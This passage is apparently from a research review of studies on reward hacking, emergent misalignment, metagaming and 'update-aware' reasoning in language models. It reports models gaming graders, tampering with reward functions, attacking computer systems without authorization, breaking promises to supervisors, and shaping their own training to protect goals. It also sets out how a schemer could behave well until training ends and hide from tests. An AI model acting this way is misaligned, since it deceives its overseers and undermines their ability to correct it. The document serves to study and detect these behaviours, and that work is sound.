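In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit a flawed reward can greatly affect how a model behaves elsewhere, which suggests that such exploitation is more than a narrow habit. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's own coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. This effect was much smaller when the instructions during training presented the exploitation as acceptable.

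The exploit earned the same reward under either set of instructions, so the reward can't explain the difference between the models. One explanation is that a model which exploits a flaw against its instructions learns to put the score above what people want, while a model with permission is still doing as it was told. The equal-updates argument doesn't apply, because the instructions are part of what the model observes and so affect the updates. A teleological explanation can therefore accommodate the result if it includes the situations in which training gave the reward, as McCoy and colleagues recommend, rather than only the fact that both models were trained to pass the tests.

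Other researchers have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using four openly available models and programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. Two of the four learned to use them when they had only read about the loopholes in invented documents.

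Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models tried to blame a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but misbehaved in 6% or fewer on each of three others. A comparison model trained the same way but without the loopholes also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, exposure to the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reward training, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiments.

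Golechha and colleagues also trained one small model under six instructions, which ranged from asking it not to exploit the loopholes to asking it to exploit them. It learned to exploit them every time, soonest when asked to and latest when asked not to. The wording somewhat affected wider misbehaviour, but without the clear benefit that Anthropic had found, and on two tests the highest rates came with instructions of the kind meant to prevent it. The result is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding because it comes from a single small model, trained with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, and later runs suggested that this penalty reduces emergent misalignment. Still, it suggests that the benefit depends on details nobody has yet identified.

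*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in some contexts and occasionally found new ones, but otherwise changed very little. This looks more like a mixture of narrow motives than a general change of character.

### A model that misbehaves when there is a score

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied what happens when developers do little to prevent exploitation. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus with a large amount of reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew were exploitable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went much further than cheating on coding tasks. In simulations, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give dangerous advice that would satisfy a grader, and it attacked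 computer systems without authorization to get the answers to a test. The model they started from never carried out such attacks. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to please the grader or get a high score.

In tests with no clear grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't earn a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current episode. They conclude that it seeks reward within each episode. This explanation fits the evidence better than scheming, since we would expect a schemer to care about what happens after the episode. It also fits better than a general desire to cause harm, which should have shown up with or without a grader.

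A mixture of motives is harder to rule out. An agent that strongly wants to succeed at any scored task, but otherwise has ordinary good habits, would behave in much the same way. Willingness to tamper with the reward function is some evidence of reward-seeking, but it does not meet Turner's standard, which requires a reliable preference for reward over the task. The more pressing problem for the developers may be that normal alignment tests gave so little sign that anything was wrong.

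### Reading a model's reasoning about its grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of OpenAI's commercial model o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, as when a model asked to write a report considers how it might be graded. Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and alignment. In some tasks it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

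This shows that o3 had come to think about reward, which can't be said of the coin agent, but it doesn't show what o3 wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that its reasoning moved between "reward", "grade" and "score", and between thinking it was in training and in a test. They often couldn't tell from the reasoning why it had misbehaved. They didn't find the kind of villainous persona that emergent misalignment can produce. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who studied o3 concludes that "we can't tell what it is", and recalls that many people dismissed it as "just" seeking reward within the episode.

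Later training makes the written reasoning even harder to use as evidence. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

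Researchers can change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match, which avoids relying on the written reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with the same o3 training run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

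The test needs graders and users to want conflicting things, because a helpful model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a particular style, decided that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models often recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

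Let $p$ be how often the model does something when it believes that the grader prefers it and the developers prefer the opposite. Let $q$ be how often it does the same thing when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Each term is the log odds of the behaviour, which keeps the measure sensitive when rates are close to 0 or 100%. A positive result means the model sides with the grader.

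In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish its task only by using it. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
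| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though it read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what nor a wish to do what the developers want can explain that change.

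Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

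They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit coding tests. On one style choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention the exploits, so these models had apparently learned something more general than a few specific exploits.

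As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. A negative result on an unfamiliar model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked. All the evidence about change over training comes from one run, in versions of the model that had received no safety training.

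Most importantly, the method doesn't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, which wants reward as a means to another goal. Both would keep their promises if they believed the grader rewarded honesty.

### Models that think about their next update

Scheming through training requires a model to think about how its present actions will affect what it later becomes. At least one publicly available model, the Chinese language model GLM-5.3, occasionally does this without prompting. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that they noticed this in transcripts of ordinary tests, which didn't mention training or future models. The model considered whether training might reinforce what it was about to do. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future,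 and took this into account.

The reasoning resembles that of Turner's imaginary robot, which leaves the reward button alone because pressing it would change its goals. In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seems to have protected goals that it thought its developers shared. But a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well until training is over. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from reward-seeking and long reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, an agent might first reason about what the grader will reward, and then about how the grader's verdict will affect it.

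*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar behaviour during training. The model sometimes avoided an action because training could reinforce it, and sometimes considered that risk and went ahead. It also sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training, or for a negative reward. A pure reward-seeker has no reason to ask for a negative reward, so something else was guiding the model at least in those cases.

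This kind of reasoning also complicates teleological explanation. A model that chooses its actions with the next training update in mind partly determines what training selects, so explaining its reward history requires describing its beliefs about training.

### What would tell the motives apart

Some of these results were predictable from the reward history. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so one could predict that models would exploit flawed tests. Højmark and colleagues also expected sensitivity to the grader to grow during reinforcement learning, and it did. But one couldn't tell from the reward history whether exploitation would spread to other behaviour, or which motive lay behind it.

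Studying models' internals has begun to supply some of the missing evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5, has different internal representations for environments that are easy to exploit and those that aren't. When researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that a representation of the scoring process helps to produce the rewarded behaviour, which is the kind of evidence researchers lacked for the coin agent. It doesn't show what the representation is for, because a schemer needs to represent its grader as much as a reward-seeker does.

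To separate the motives, a test has to create a situation in which they recommend different actions, and the agent has to believe in it:

| Situation | Intended motive | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Mixture of narrow motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader and the developers want the same thing | Does it | Does it | Does it | Does it, if it resembles training |
| The grader rewards something the developers don't want | Follows the developers | Follows the grader | Follows the grader if that protects its goal | Follows old habits |
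| Developers offer a reward for misbehaving and will then retrain the model | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses, to avoid retraining | Depends on the habits |
| Nobody is scoring the model or will train it again | Behaves as intended | Unclear | Pursues its own goal | Follows old habits |

The experiments with invented documents create the second situation. The third situation would separate reward-seekers from schemers, but not schemers from well-meaning agents, because both refuse. The fourth would separate those two, but it is very hard to stage because a capable schemer may suspect that someone is watching. Better models may also notice that documents have altered their beliefs, and hide their reaction.

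Testing a model's internals could help when its behaviour is consistent with pursuing reward either for itself or as a means to a later goal. Interfering with the model's representation of what happens after training should change how hard it tries to satisfy the grader if reward is only a means, but should make little difference if it pursues reward for itself. Nobody can yet do this reliably, partly because researchers would first have to find the right representation. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, the teams that succeeded had the training data to guide them.

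What an agent pursues may also change during training. A schemer that only ever has occasion to earn reward might gradually lose the rest of its motive through disuse and become a plain reward-seeker. GLM-5.3 may have changed in the opposite direction, from reasoning about reward to reasoning about its future self. Researchers who test only the finished model would miss either change, and Højmark and Newman recommend looking for this kind of reasoning throughout training.
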